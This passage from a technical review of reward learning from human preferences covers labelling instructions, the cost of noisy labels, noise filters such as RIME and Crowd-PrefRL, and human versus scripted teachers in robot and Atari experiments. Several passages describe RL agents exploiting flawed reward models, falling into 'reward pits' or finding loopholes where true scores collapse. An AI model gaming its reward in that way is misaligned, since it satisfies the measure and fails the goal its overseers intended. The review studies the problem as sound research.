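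Similar precautions are common in other crowdsourcing. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two paid raters went through four worked examples and a comprehension check before scoring advice from language models. Such precautions add little to the total cost when each worker labels a lot. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it, which adds less than 2% to the five hours that one person would need for 5,000 labels.

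When many workers each provide only a few labels, introducing them to the task can take longer than the labelling. For *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot-arm videos for each of two tasks, giving 500 labels per task. At 3.6 seconds a vote, 500 comparisons would take half an hour. If each person first spent five minutes on an introduction, the introductions would take 50 minutes in total. A few experienced workers are therefore cheaper than a crowd, but their personal habits have more influence on the labels.

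The researchers' own time is likely to cost more than either. One vote on each of 2,000 short clips costs $24, which would not cover the time needed to write clear instructions, label examples and check the answers.

### Reward design in the instructions

Yuan and colleagues wrote instructions for driving on a straight road that are quite close to a reward function. Workers had to apply the rules in these instructions in order.

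1. A car that reaches the end point is better than one that doesn't. A car that avoids collisions and stays within bounds is better than one that fails to.
2. If the average speeds differ by more than 3 metres per second, the faster car is better.
3. A car that always keeps to the lane leading to the end point is better than one that does not.
4. If the cars spent similar time in that lane and their speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second, the worker may call a tie.

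Crowdsourcing the labels moved part of the work of reward design into the instructions, because somebody still had to decide what counts as good driving and in what order. The rules cover much the same criteria as the eight-part reward function that the same team wrote for these tasks.

The ranked rules are easier to get right because the writer doesn't have to decide how many metres of progress offset a collision. The first rule ranks a parked car above one that crashes, however far the second car got, while the hand-written reward could fail to do so.

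People can also fill gaps in the rules that would be a fault in a program. If both cars keep to the correct lane and their speeds differ by 1 metre per second, none of the four rules decides between them, and the worker has to use common sense. But people can't measure speeds exactly, as a program can. Each clip covers five seconds of driving, so a speed difference of 0.2 metres per second changes the distance travelled by only one metre, which is hard to see in two separate videos.

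The instructions for the two-legged walking robot leave more to the worker's judgement. Workers should rank a robot that is about to fall or walks abnormally below one that walks normally, even if it gets further. People can easily recognise an abnormal walk, but it is hard to define in code. The instructions also list the lowest possible energy use as a goal, though nobody can judge energy use from a video.

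The wording of instructions to contractors can affect the result. Christiano and colleagues told contractors that a four-legged robot should above all stand upright, and the agent trained on their labels did much better than one trained on scripted labels. The researchers attribute the difference to this instruction. The scripted reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful.

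Reward design can also influence labels through what annotators see on the screen. In the human experiment for *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers saw each segment's total hand-written reward above the clips, as a reference for difficult pairs. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. But when a volunteer could not otherwise decide, the total could settle the choice, and the project would then be using a person's time to collect a label that the hand-written reward could have supplied.

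## Errors in crowdsourced labels and the extra data they require

Mistakes in human labels increase the number of labels a project has to buy. If the mistakes are random, a reward model needs, in theory, about 1.6 times as many labels when 10% are wrong and more than six times as many when 30% are wrong. But much of what researchers report as noise is not random, and buying more labels does not correct a mistake that most workers share.

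### Four kinds of disagreement

Researchers usually measure label errors by counting how often people's answers disagree with a hand-written reward function or with each other. These disagreements have several causes.

Some labeling errors are random slips, such as a wrong key press or a moment of inattention. Ibarz and colleagues count the mistakes in their Atari labels, 5% to 10% of all labels, as slips of this kind.

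Other disagreements come from differences between workers, who may vary in care or want different things from the agent. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowdsourced labels that Yuan and colleagues collected to test a method for choosing informative queries. The method did much worse than random selection on two tasks, one with a pen in a robot hand and one in a maze. The paper suggests this happened because the labels mix several patterns of preference, but does not test this explanation.

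Ties also look like errors. A worker who has to choose between two equally good segments picks at random, so a script that detects a tiny difference will contradict about half of the answers. These errors do little harm. In the racing game Enduro, points accumulate continuously, so the scripted teacher of Ibarz and colleagues preferred one clip even when the two were nearly identical. The reward model could not predict many of these answers, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. The agent still learned to play well because the model had learned to recognize the important events, such as crashes.

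Finally, people's standards may differ from the reward function. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, contractors penalised deaths, although the game deducts no points for them. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart.

A high enough error rate can show that labellers are judging by a different standard from the reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the hand-written reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset for the pen task and 55% in another. Random labels would contradict the reward only half the time, so random mistakes cannot explain a rate of 60%. The labellers were probably judging by something other than the reward, although the paper treats the disagreement as exceptionally heavy noise. A different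 standard might also explain the poor result on the pen task in *Subspace Inference*.

Asking one person the same question twice separates slips from differences between people, but few datasets include such repeats. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used two that do, both of which contain scores out of 100 for text instead of comparisons. In the first, PRISM, people had scored chatbot answers. Of 683 cases in which the same person scored two nearly identical items, 20% had scores that differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

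The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a request is, and 36% of them differed by more than 15 points between paired requests. This overstates the inconsistency, because four of the seven pairs differed in ways that should change the rating. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, the figure was 29%. A person whose scores drift may still rank two items correctly when they appear side by side, so these figures are not error rates for comparisons.

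### What random slips cost

Suppose a reward model picks the wrong segment on a share r of pairs, and each label is wrong with probability e. The model contradicts a label in two situations. Either the label is right and the model is wrong, with probability (1 − e) · r, or the label is wrong and the model is right, with probability e · (1 − r). Adding these gives

share of labels contradicted = e + (1 − 2e) · r.

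*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) sets out a result from 1988 that label errors make the difference between two models harder to see. Suppose one reward model is wrong on 10% of pairs and another on 20%. With perfect labels, the gap between them is 10 percentage points. If 10% of labels are wrong, the models disagree with 18% and 26% of the labels, a gap of 8 points. If 30% are wrong, they disagree with 34% and 38%, so the better model still looks better, but by only 4 points.

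Chance variation in a measured share shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so it takes four times as many labels to detect a gap half as wide. Slips shrink every gap by the factor 1 − 2e, so the number of labels has to grow by

1 / (1 − 2e)².

Labeling errors multiply the number of labels needed by 1.56 at an error rate of 10%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. At 50% no number of labels is enough, because the answers carry no information.

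The same factor appears in a formal guarantee. Suppose a learner chooses among K candidate models, one of which is perfect, by taking the model that contradicts the fewest labels. To end up with a model that errs on less than a share a of pairs, with a chance of failure of at most q, it is enough to have

2 · ln(2K / q) / (a² · (1 − 2e)²)

labels. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings, so a measure of its flexibility replaces the logarithm, but the factor for slips stays.

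The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. Real errors are probably more common on difficult pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts to language models produce more disagreement. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) distinguishes uniform from uneven noise in comparisons of an agent's behaviour. If the errors fall mostly on close pairs, the formula overstates their effect, as Li and colleagues' walker experiment suggests.

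Researchers can estimate the factor from how often workers disagree, without knowing any correct answers. Two workers who each err with probability e disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is D = 2e(1 − e). Since (1 − 2e)² = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = 1 − 2D, the factor 1 / (1 − 2e)² equals 1 / (1 − 2D). *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) puts realistic disagreement between human labellers at around 25%. If all of it came from slips, each person would be wrong about 15% of the time, and a project would need twice as many labels as with a perfect teacher.

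The number of extra labels needed therefore depends heavily on whether a reported noise figure counts slips or disagreement over close pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling* lists noise shares for three public datasets of human preferences: 4% for HelpSteer, 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP. A 48% rate of slips would require about 500 times as many labels, while the same rate of disagreement over close pairs might require very few extra labels.

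### Simulated slips in Atari games

Ibarz and colleagues tested the effect of slips alone by adding mistakes to scripted labels at different rates. They used nine Atari games, each with 6,800 labels and some human demonstrations. By the formula, 6,800 labels with 10% wrong are worth about 4,350 correct ones, so mistakes at that rate should do only modest harm where labels are not scarce.

Ibarz and colleagues found that mistakes at the 5% to 10% rate they had observed in people had only a minor effect in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are rare, so most pairs of clips contain none and are labeled as ties. Only a few labels carry information about the goal, so each mistake among them matters more. Rare rewards cannot be the whole explanation, however, because they are also rare in Private Eye, which Ibarz and colleagues do not single out as sensitive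 to mistakes.

They also saw runs in which the true score fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model scored too highly. The formula does not account for this because it counts errors over a fixed set of pairs, whereas the agent searches for behaviour that the model scores highly.

### How RIME filters suspect labels

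RIME, a method by Cheng and colleagues, uses the reward model to identify which labels are likely to be reliable. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual mistakes, so a label to which the model assigns a very low probability may well be wrong.

The threshold for suspecting a label comes from a lower bound on the loss of wrong labels. If the loss on correct labels is never more than ρ, the model gives each correct answer a probability of at least exp(−ρ), which leaves at most 1 − exp(−ρ) for the wrong answer. A wrong label therefore has a loss of at least −log(1 − exp(−ρ)). For example, if ρ is 0.3, the model gives correct answers a probability of at least 0.74, and wrong labels have a loss of at least 1.35.

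At each update of the reward model, RIME sorts the labels by their loss.

1. It keeps labels below a threshold based on this bound. The threshold includes an allowance for unfamiliar behaviour, which shrinks as training goes on.
2. It reverses labels with a loss above 6.9, to which the model gives a probability of less than one in a thousand.
3. It leaves out the labels in between.

A filter like this needs a sensible reward model from the start. RIME therefore trains the model during the exploration period, before any labels arrive, to predict the bonus the agent gets for reaching new states. This also reduces the drop in performance when training on labels begins. On Walker with 30% of labels wrong, PEBBLE scored 431. The filter alone raised this to 457, the early training alone raised it to 483, and the two together raised it to 741.

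Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of labels, which allows a rough test of the formula. Twice as many labels at an error rate of 20% should be worth slightly more than the original number at 10%, because 2 × 0.36 is 0.72, compared with 0.64.

| Task | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 20% wrong, twice the labels | RIME, 10% wrong | RIME, 20% wrong, twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (500 or 1,000 labels) | 749 | 656 | 909 | 894 |
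| Quadruped (2,000 or 4,000) | 292 | 212 | 484 | 477 |
| Button Press (10,000 or 20,000) | 93.1% | 26.2% | 99.9% | 93.4% |

RIME comes close to the prediction on all three tasks. PEBBLE falls short of it, and on Button Press the extra labels hardly help. These are averages of five runs with a wide spread, but PEBBLE's drop on Button Press is too large to dismiss. The formula therefore seems to give the cost for a method that handles errors well, and a project using an ordinary method may pay much more.

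RIME also fails when the error rate approaches 50%. With 40% of labels wrong, increasing the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the Walker score only from 498 to 555. According to the formula, those 10,000 labels should have been more useful than 500 labels with 10% wrong, but the 500 labels gave a score of 909. This is plausibly because the filter relies on the model's predictions, which are poor when the model has learned from so many wrong labels.

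All of these errors were simulated by flipping labels at random. Such errors are easier for the filter to catch, because a flipped label stands out when one option in a pair is obviously better. RIME was tested with human labels only on the backflip task, and those labels came from five students.

### More pairs or more votes

Instead of labelling more pairs, a project can have three workers label each pair and take the majority vote. The majority is wrong if at least two workers err, which has a probability of 3e²(1 − e) + e³, or 2.8% at an error rate e of 10%. The project would then need only 1.12 times as many pairs as with a perfect teacher, but about 3.4 times as many votes, because each pair gets three. With one vote per pair, it would need 1.56 times as many pairs and votes.

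The table gives the number of votes required to match one error-free label.

| Error rate of one worker | Votes needed, one per pair | Error rate of a majority of three | Votes needed, three per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 | 0.7% | 3.09 |
| 10% | 1.56 | 2.8% | 3.37 |
| 20% | 2.78 | 10.4% | 4.78 |
| 30% | 6.25 | 21.6% | 9.30 |
| 40% | 25.0 | 35.2% | 34.2 |

Collecting one vote per pair costs less than collecting several at every error rate below 50%, provided that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, and that new pairs cost nothing. The last condition usually holds in simulation, where the agent produces far more behaviour than anyone could label.

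If the first two workers agree, a third vote can't change the result, so it can be skipped. At an error rate of 10%, the first two agree 82% of the time, and skipping the third vote in those cases lowers the total from 3.4 to about 2.4 votes, still well above 1.56. *Minority Reports* (2025) tested a related idea on records of more than 200,000 real crowdsourced tasks. Skipping votes that were unlikely to change the majority cut the cost by 35% and preserved more than 99.9% of the majority answers.

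*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) proves that for its method, with a fixed budget and plentiful images, one label per image is best if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time. In the paper's experiments, single labels gave the best results even with much less accurate workers. One of these experiments used real crowdsourced labels and compared one to seven labels per image on a budget of 35,000 labels.

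Repeated votes are still worthwhile when pairs are scarce or when the labels are for a test set. If a project has only 500 pairs, perhaps because each requires a run on a real robot, and workers err 30% of the time, single votes are as useful as 80 correct labels and majorities of three are as useful as about 160. In a test set where 10% of single votes are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to be only 90% accurate, and using majorities of three raises that figure to 97%.

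Repeated votes may also help when the training method is sensitive to label errors. A majority of three reduces an error rate of 20% to about 10%. On Button Press, PEBBLE succeeded 93% of the time with 10,000 labels at a 10% error rate, but only 26% of the time with 20,000 labels at a 20% error rate. A project using PEBBLE might therefore do better with three votes on each of 10,000 pairs than with one vote on each of 30,000, although Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

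### Finding the reliable workers

Repeated votes also show which workers are reliable, which can be more useful than the corrected labels. One label from a worker who errs 5% of the time is about as informative as five from a worker who errs 30% of the time. Yuan and colleagues screened workers with pairs that experts had already answered, but other methods need no expert answers.

Crowd-PrefRL is one of these methods. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use the pattern of agreement between workers to estimate how reliable each one is. Write each answer as +1 for segment A and −1 for segment B. If two workers err independently at rates e₁ and e₂, the average product of their answers is

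(1 − 2e₁) · (1 − 2e₂).

Suppose the average product is 0.64 for workers 1 and 2, and 0.16 for each of them with worker 3. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.64 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.64, so worker 1's error rate, e₁, is 10%. The same calculation gives 10% for worker 2 and 40% for worker 3. It assumes that most of the workers do better than chance, but it doesn't require knowing any correct answers.

With more workers, Crowd-PrefRL puts all of these agreements into a covariance matrix and computes its leading eigenvector, which gives each worker a weight. Reliable workers get large weights. Crowd-PrefRL then labels each pair with the answer that has the larger weighted total.

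Chhan and colleagues tested a weighted vote on simulated crowds of 7, 11 or 15 workers, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority in about 90% of the crowds, usually by no more than four percentage points. It helped most when the workers differed widely in reliability. They then trained agents on weighted-vote labels from a crowd of 15 for which the gain was about four points. These agents outscored agents trained on majority labels on all three walking and running tasks. The advantage was smaller with a second crowd, for which the two kinds of vote were about equally accurate.

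The weights can also reveal a group with a different goal. In one simulation, 11 workers wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups early in training, but not after the robot could do both, because the groups no longer disagreed about its behaviour.

The tests used simulated workers, and every worker had to label every pair, which makes the method expensive for collecting training data. With 15 workers, each label takes 15 votes, whereas 6.25 single votes at a 30% error rate would achieve the same as one error-free label.

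Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, propose a cheaper way to use repeated votes. Many workers first label a small set of items, and the majority answers serve as an answer key. The project then scores each worker against the key and has only the best workers label the remaining items, with one label per item. This works especially well when a large crowd contains a few experts who are hard to identify beforehand. Their argument is mathematical, with no experiment, but it explains why repeated votes on a small part of the data can be worthwhile even when repeating them for every item is wasteful.

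Khetan and colleagues collect only one label per item. They train a model on these labels, check how often each worker agrees with its predictions, and retrain it with more weight on labels from workers who agree more often. Each worker has to label enough items for the agreement rate to be reliable, so this method suits a small team better than a large crowd whose members each contribute a few minutes.

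### Biases that the crowd shares

Collecting more votes or more pairs cannot correct a mistake that most workers make. If 60% of workers prefer the wrong segment on some kind of pair, a majority vote of three workers is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 15 is wrong 79% of the time. Labelling more pairs of that kind only trains the reward model to match the workers' wrong preference more precisely.

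Methods for detecting unreliable labels can make errors worse when most workers make the same mistake. Crowd-PrefRL assumes that most workers share the intended goal, so it would give low weights to the few who judge correctly. RIME would probably discard or reverse their labels once the reward model had learned the majority's view.

Inconsistent raters can bias the labels. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the raters judged requests to be less harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Averaging over more raters of the same kind would not remove this bias. The researchers could not predict who would be inconsistent from people's demographic, ideological or psychological traits, so a project cannot easily screen out such raters at recruitment. It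 is unclear whether removing them improves reward models.

The backflip experiment suggests that some disagreements with a hand-written reward are harmless. The students disagreed with the reward on nearly 40% of pairs. If all of these disagreements had been random errors, the students' 100 labels would have carried about as much information as four correct ones, far too few to teach a backflip. RIME still learned the backflip, so many of the disagreements must have been about close pairs or have reflected a consistent standard of the students' own that also favoured backflips.

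## Human and scripted labels compared while an agent trains

In three studies, people and scripts labelled behaviour while the agent was still learning. People were usually somewhat worse teachers than the script, though on a few tasks they were better. The largest study also found that human labels worked better than scripted ones at the very start of training and worse at the end. Several explanations fit that pattern, and no experiment has yet tested which is correct.

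### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks with 700 human labels each. They trained other agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a scripted oracle, and others on the true reward. Agents with 700 scripted labels nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Agents with 1,400 did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the reward model had learned to assign reward to whatever usually comes before a high reward.

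The human labels were typically only slightly less effective than the scripted ones. On the worst tasks they were half as efficient, so an agent learned about as much from 700 human labels as from 350 scripted ones, and on the best tasks they were equally efficient. Human labels did clearly better on only one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant, where the instruction to prefer an upright robot gave them the advantage.

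On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 contractor labels per game mostly did as well as agents trained on 5,500 scripted labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 scripted labels, so by that measure a human label was worth about 0.6 of a scripted one.

Random labelling mistakes could explain most of this gap. By the formula for random errors, a ratio of 5,500 to 3,300 labels corresponds to an error rate of 11%, and labels that are half as efficient correspond to 15%. Contractors in the later Atari study by Ibarz and colleagues mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs. Christiano and colleagues also suggest that different contractors labelling the same run may have judged differently, and that their uneven pace may have concentrated the labels on a narrow part of the game. The loss is cheap to make up when clips are short, since the extra 2,200 labels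 cost about $26 at 1.2 cents each.

Two games did not fit the pattern. On Q\*bert, the agent trained with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, people were much better teachers than the script. An agent that moves at random hardly ever passes another car, so it seldom discovers that passing earns a reward, but the contractors gave it credit for getting closer to passing.

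Each comparison sets one run with human labels against the average of five scripted runs for the robot tasks, or three for the games, so the result for any one task could be due to chance. Labelling was also irregular on three of the robot tasks. One of the researchers labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and on Hopper a contractor departed from the labelling schedule and the agent's progress was uneven. The overall finding that human labels are a little weaker than scripted ones rests on fifteen tasks, so it is much more reliable than the ranking on any one of them.

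### When people reward progress

In Enduro, the contractors did reward shaping, which means giving credit for steps towards a goal as well as for the goal itself. Reward shaping should be one of the main advantages of human teachers, especially in games where the agent rarely reaches a reward by chance. Ibarz and colleagues expected to see this advantage but mostly found the opposite.

Agents trained on nine Atari games for 50 million steps each. In the experiments with human labels, every agent first learned from recordings of an expert player. Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning then supplied 6,800 labels, or 3,400 in a cheaper version, and a script supplied the same numbers. People were better teachers than the script only in Beamrider, probably because of reward shaping. They were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and similar to the script in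 the other five games.

Labeling mistakes probably don't explain the results in Breakout and Pong, because simulated mistakes at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games. Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward each model predicted for a stretch of play against the points the game gave for it. In these two games and in Montezuma's Revenge, the predictions of the model trained on human labels did not follow the score, which suggests that the contractors had a different goal. They had valued hitting the ball above scoring, and in Montezuma's Revenge they had penalized deaths, so the agent became passive to avoid dying. Montezuma's Revenge is also unusually sensitive to labeling mistakes, so it is hard to say how much of its poor result comes from the contractors' goal and how much from their mistakes. In Pong, at least, a shortage of labels was part of the problem, since the agent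 trained on human labels improved a lot when it got more of them.

The contractors also tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They presumably meant to encourage exploration, but the labels produced what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeats a fruitless behaviour because the reward model keeps rewarding it.

For example, a pit can form if a reward model learns to give 1 point for each step towards a door and 0 for each step away from it. An agent that walks ten steps to the door earns 10 points, while an agent that paces back and forth in front of it earns a point every second step, or 50 points in 100 steps. Pacing would earn nothing if each step back subtracted a point, but the contractors only chose the more promising of two clips. Those choices don't ensure that the reward for an advance and the penalty for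 a retreat cancel out. The contractors also couldn't tell from a clip of less than two seconds that the agent had already made the same advance twenty times.

This may be why shaping worked in Enduro and failed elsewhere. Enduro is a racing game, so an agent that repeats the rewarded behaviour keeps passing cars, which is the goal. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb down a ladder, fetch a key and go back the way it came, so a fixed preference for one direction eventually hinders it.

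Even in Enduro, the advantage of human labels depended on the learning algorithm. With scripted labels and no recordings of expert play, the agent in the earlier study by Christiano and colleagues scored 0, while Ibarz and colleagues used a different algorithm and their agent scored about 1,600 points. Their agent could discover how to pass other cars by itself, so it didn't need human labels to guide it.

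The failure on Q\*bert did not recur either. Over clips of 25 steps, the reward model trained on human labels did not distinguish between colouring one tile and colouring two, while the model trained on scripted labels did. Over 1,000 steps, the rewards from both models tracked the score well. The agents also performed similarly, so the coarse human labels did no lasting damage, at least for an agent that had already been given demonstrations of expert play.

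Under some conditions, human feedback can train better agents than a reward function written by experts. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people who each scored an agent continuously for five or ten minutes as it played simple visual games. They turned the scores into comparisons by pairing moments from the same five seconds, trained a reward model for each person, and used votes from the 50 models to produce new labels. In the more complex games, agents trained with these labels outperformed those trained on a dense reward written by experts. During the first phase of training, the agents also received the game's own reward for success, so the result is stronger evidence that human feedback can supplement a simple reward function than that it can replace one.

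### A crowd of 2,033 people

Metcalf and colleagues ran the most careful of the three comparisons. Their agents controlled a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps and received 100 labels in each of ten rounds, the first at step 10,000 and the last at step 190,000. It received no new labels during the remaining 310,000 steps.

In the human version, 50 people voted on every pair. They could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "cannot tell", and the most common answer became the label. In the scripted version, an oracle teacher labelled the pairs. The researchers trained each kind of agent ten times. They divided the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward for the same number of steps, and averaged this ratio over each period.

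| Task | Crowd, steps 0 to 190,000 | Script, steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Script, steps 190,000 to 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Agents trained with human and scripted labels performed almost equally well until the last round of labels. Afterwards, the agents with scripted labels pulled ahead on every task, by 0.35 for standing, 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running. The reported spread of these later averages was at most 0.05. The agents with human labels kept improving on walking and running, but more slowly. On standing, they stayed level while the agents with scripted labels came close to the maximum.

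The first round allows a cleaner comparison because no agent had received feedback yet, so people and the script judged the same 200 pairs for all three tasks. The crowd could not judge 27, which left 173. Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on 100 of these, trained agents on the models for 20,000 steps, and found that the human labels worked better than the scripted ones on all three tasks.

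They then tried to improve the human labels by selecting the 100 pairs on which the voters agreed most. The table includes these results and the share of pairs on which the crowd's label matched the script's.

| Task | Script | Crowd, random pairs | Crowd, highest agreement | Crowd, lowest agreement | Labels that match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 71% |
| Walk | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 75% |
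| Run | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.08 | 0.87 | 58% |

The ratio of 1.01 for running means that the agent had caught up with one trained on the true reward for equally long. That agent had probably learned little by then, because running takes a long time to learn, so both may still have been unable to run. The early lead of the agents trained on crowd labels was also brief, and over the first 190,000 steps as a whole they did no better than those trained on scripted labels.

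The matching rates are low partly because the crowd often called ties in this round, the script never did, and every tie counts as a mismatch. At a rate of 58%, the other 42% of comparisons therefore include ties as well as any where people and script chose opposite clips. A low rate also did no obvious harm, since the two teachers agreed least about running, where their agents were closest.

### Why people may help early

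Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early advantage to these ties. At the start of training the robot mostly flails, so two clips differ very little. The oracle teacher still labels one clip as better, which trains the reward model on a difference that hardly exists. Labeling the clips as a tie avoids this.

The results of selecting pairs by agreement fit this explanation. The measure of agreement is close to zero when the votes are evenly spread, so selecting the highest values probably removed most of the ties. This lowered the crowd's result to the script's level on standing and well below it on walking. On running, the crowd's result rose slightly, but within the variation between runs. Selecting the pairs with the lowest agreement did worst on all three tasks, so a reward model seems to need both clear choices and ties. A project that pays for several votes per pair and keeps only the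 unanimous pairs may be discarding useful data.

If ties explain the advantage, it has little to do with human judgement, and a script could have it too, as the Equal teacher did with the four-legged robot in B-Pref. Metcalf and colleagues compared the crowd only with an oracle, so they can't tell whether a script with a tie threshold would have closed the gap. People can also lose the advantage if their instructions discourage ties. *Residual Reward Models* asked the volunteers in its human experiment to avoid ties so that every query would produce a decision.

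People may have contributed something besides ties, such as credit for an awkward movement that looks like the beginning of standing up. The published results don't separate this from the effect of the ties. Replacing the crowd's ties with the script's choices and training again could separate them.

### Why people may fall behind late

Metcalf and colleagues prefer the explanation that judging becomes harder as the agent improves. Two clips of competent walking look much alike, so people can no longer see which is better, but a script can still find a difference by adding up the rewards.

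In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) showed five people 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and asked which was closer to a reference video in the height and tilt of its body. When the two were almost equally close to the reference, people answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time. When the difference was large, they always chose and were always right. An agent that improves gradually is likely to produce many close pairs, because each version of its policy differs only slightly from the last. Li and colleagues add that people without expertise may not notice that two clips are equivalent, and so answer unreliably when they should report a tie.

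But the votes of the large crowd fit this explanation poorly. Metcalf and colleagues measured how far voters agreed with one another using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

P is the probability that two randomly chosen voters give the same answer about the same pair. Pₑ is the probability that they would agree if everybody answered at random, using each option as often as the crowd did overall. Kappa is 1 when all voters agree on every pair, and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. If 40% of all votes go to the first clip, 40% to the second, 15% to ties and 5% to "cannot tell", then Pₑ is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0.0225 + 0.0025, or 0.345. In that case, two voters would agree 41% of the time at a kappa of 0.1, and 64% of the time at a kappa of 0.45.

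Kappa was about 0.1 in the first round and 0.45 in the last. Voters agreed far more by the end, which suggests that the clips had not become harder to judge. "Cannot tell" removed 27 pairs in the first round and no more than that in any later round. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that judging seems to get easier during training, because more pairs contain one clip that is clearly better, but they also conclude that it gets harder. Both could be true of different pairs, with most becoming easier and a few, perhaps the ones that matter most for the final improvement, becoming too close in quality to judge.

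Agreement between the crowd's and the script's labels is inconclusive evidence for this explanation. It fell in the last two rounds for walking, as the explanation predicts, but rose slightly for standing, where agents trained on the crowd's labels fell furthest behind.

High agreement together with a low score could also mean that the voters shared a goal that differed from the script's, which the score would count as a failure. The walking task gives a hint of this, because the agent trained on human labels ran, with both feet off the ground at once. Metcalf and colleagues took their walking instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who did not mention keeping a foot on the ground, so the voters may have followed the instructions correctly. In the standing task, the voters may also have been satisfied with a posture that earns only part of the reward, though nobody has checked this.

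People's standards may also change as they watch an agent improve. Ji and Chen suspect that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect it to succeed. In their recordings, the same person often gave very different scores to similar behaviour, but simple inconsistency would produce the same pattern. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* allows for such changes by merging the lowest grades on its rating scale once the agent does better. The problem is probably smaller for comparisons, since a person who has become stricter can still say which of two clips is better. Changing standards are also an unlikely explanation for the large crowd, whose members gave 138 votes on average and mostly saw only a small part of the training.

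The gap opened just when the labels stopped, so another possible cause is that the agents exploited errors in their reward models. From then on, each agent trained against a fixed reward model for 310,000 steps, with nobody to correct the model if the agent found behaviour that it scored too highly. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs with scripted labels and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes, and their true scores collapsed while the predicted reward rose. The walking robots that learned from scripted labels also had a frozen reward model and did well, so freezing alone can't be the cause. A model trained on human labels may have had more errors for the agent to exploit. If so, a few more rounds of labels might have closed much of the gap.

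The design complicates all of these explanations because people and the script no longer judged the same behaviour after the first round. Each labelled clips of agents that had learned from its own earlier labels. If an agent had learned to stand in a crouch, its teacher would have compared mostly clips of crouching. The reward model could then be poor because the labels were bad or because the clips never included anything better, and the final score is the same in both cases.

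The agents trained on human labels may have had an extra disadvantage. Collecting 50 votes on each of 200 pairs, in ten rounds for each of three tasks, would take 300,000 votes, which is close to the actual total of about 280,000. Labelling separate clips for each of the ten training runs would have taken about ten times as many. The runs must therefore have shared their human labels, and most of these agents learned largely from comparisons of another agent's behaviour. If the script labelled every agent's own clips, as is usual, part of the late gap could come from the high price of human votes rather than from any weakness in human judgement.

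Measuring the quality of the labels alone would require both teachers to label the same clips and the agents to train only on those labels. Metcalf and colleagues had most of what this requires, because they computed a scripted label for every pair of clips the crowd had judged, to check how often the two matched. But they trained agents on each set of labels only for the first round, in which the agents trained on the crowd's labels did better.

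## Human and scripted labels compared on fixed datasets

With a fixed dataset, people and a script can label the same clips, so neither is at a disadvantage because of which clips it saw. In these experiments, human labels have usually worked about as well as scripted ones. This is weaker evidence for human labels than it seems, because the learning algorithm and the type of reward model often affect the result more than the teacher does, and on some tasks an agent can score well with no labels at all.

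### The largest benchmark

Yuan and colleagues built the Uni-RLHF benchmark from their crowdsourced labels, usually 2,000 per task. They trained policies offline using either a reward model fitted to the crowdsourced labels, a reward model fitted to an oracle teacher's labels, or the true reward.

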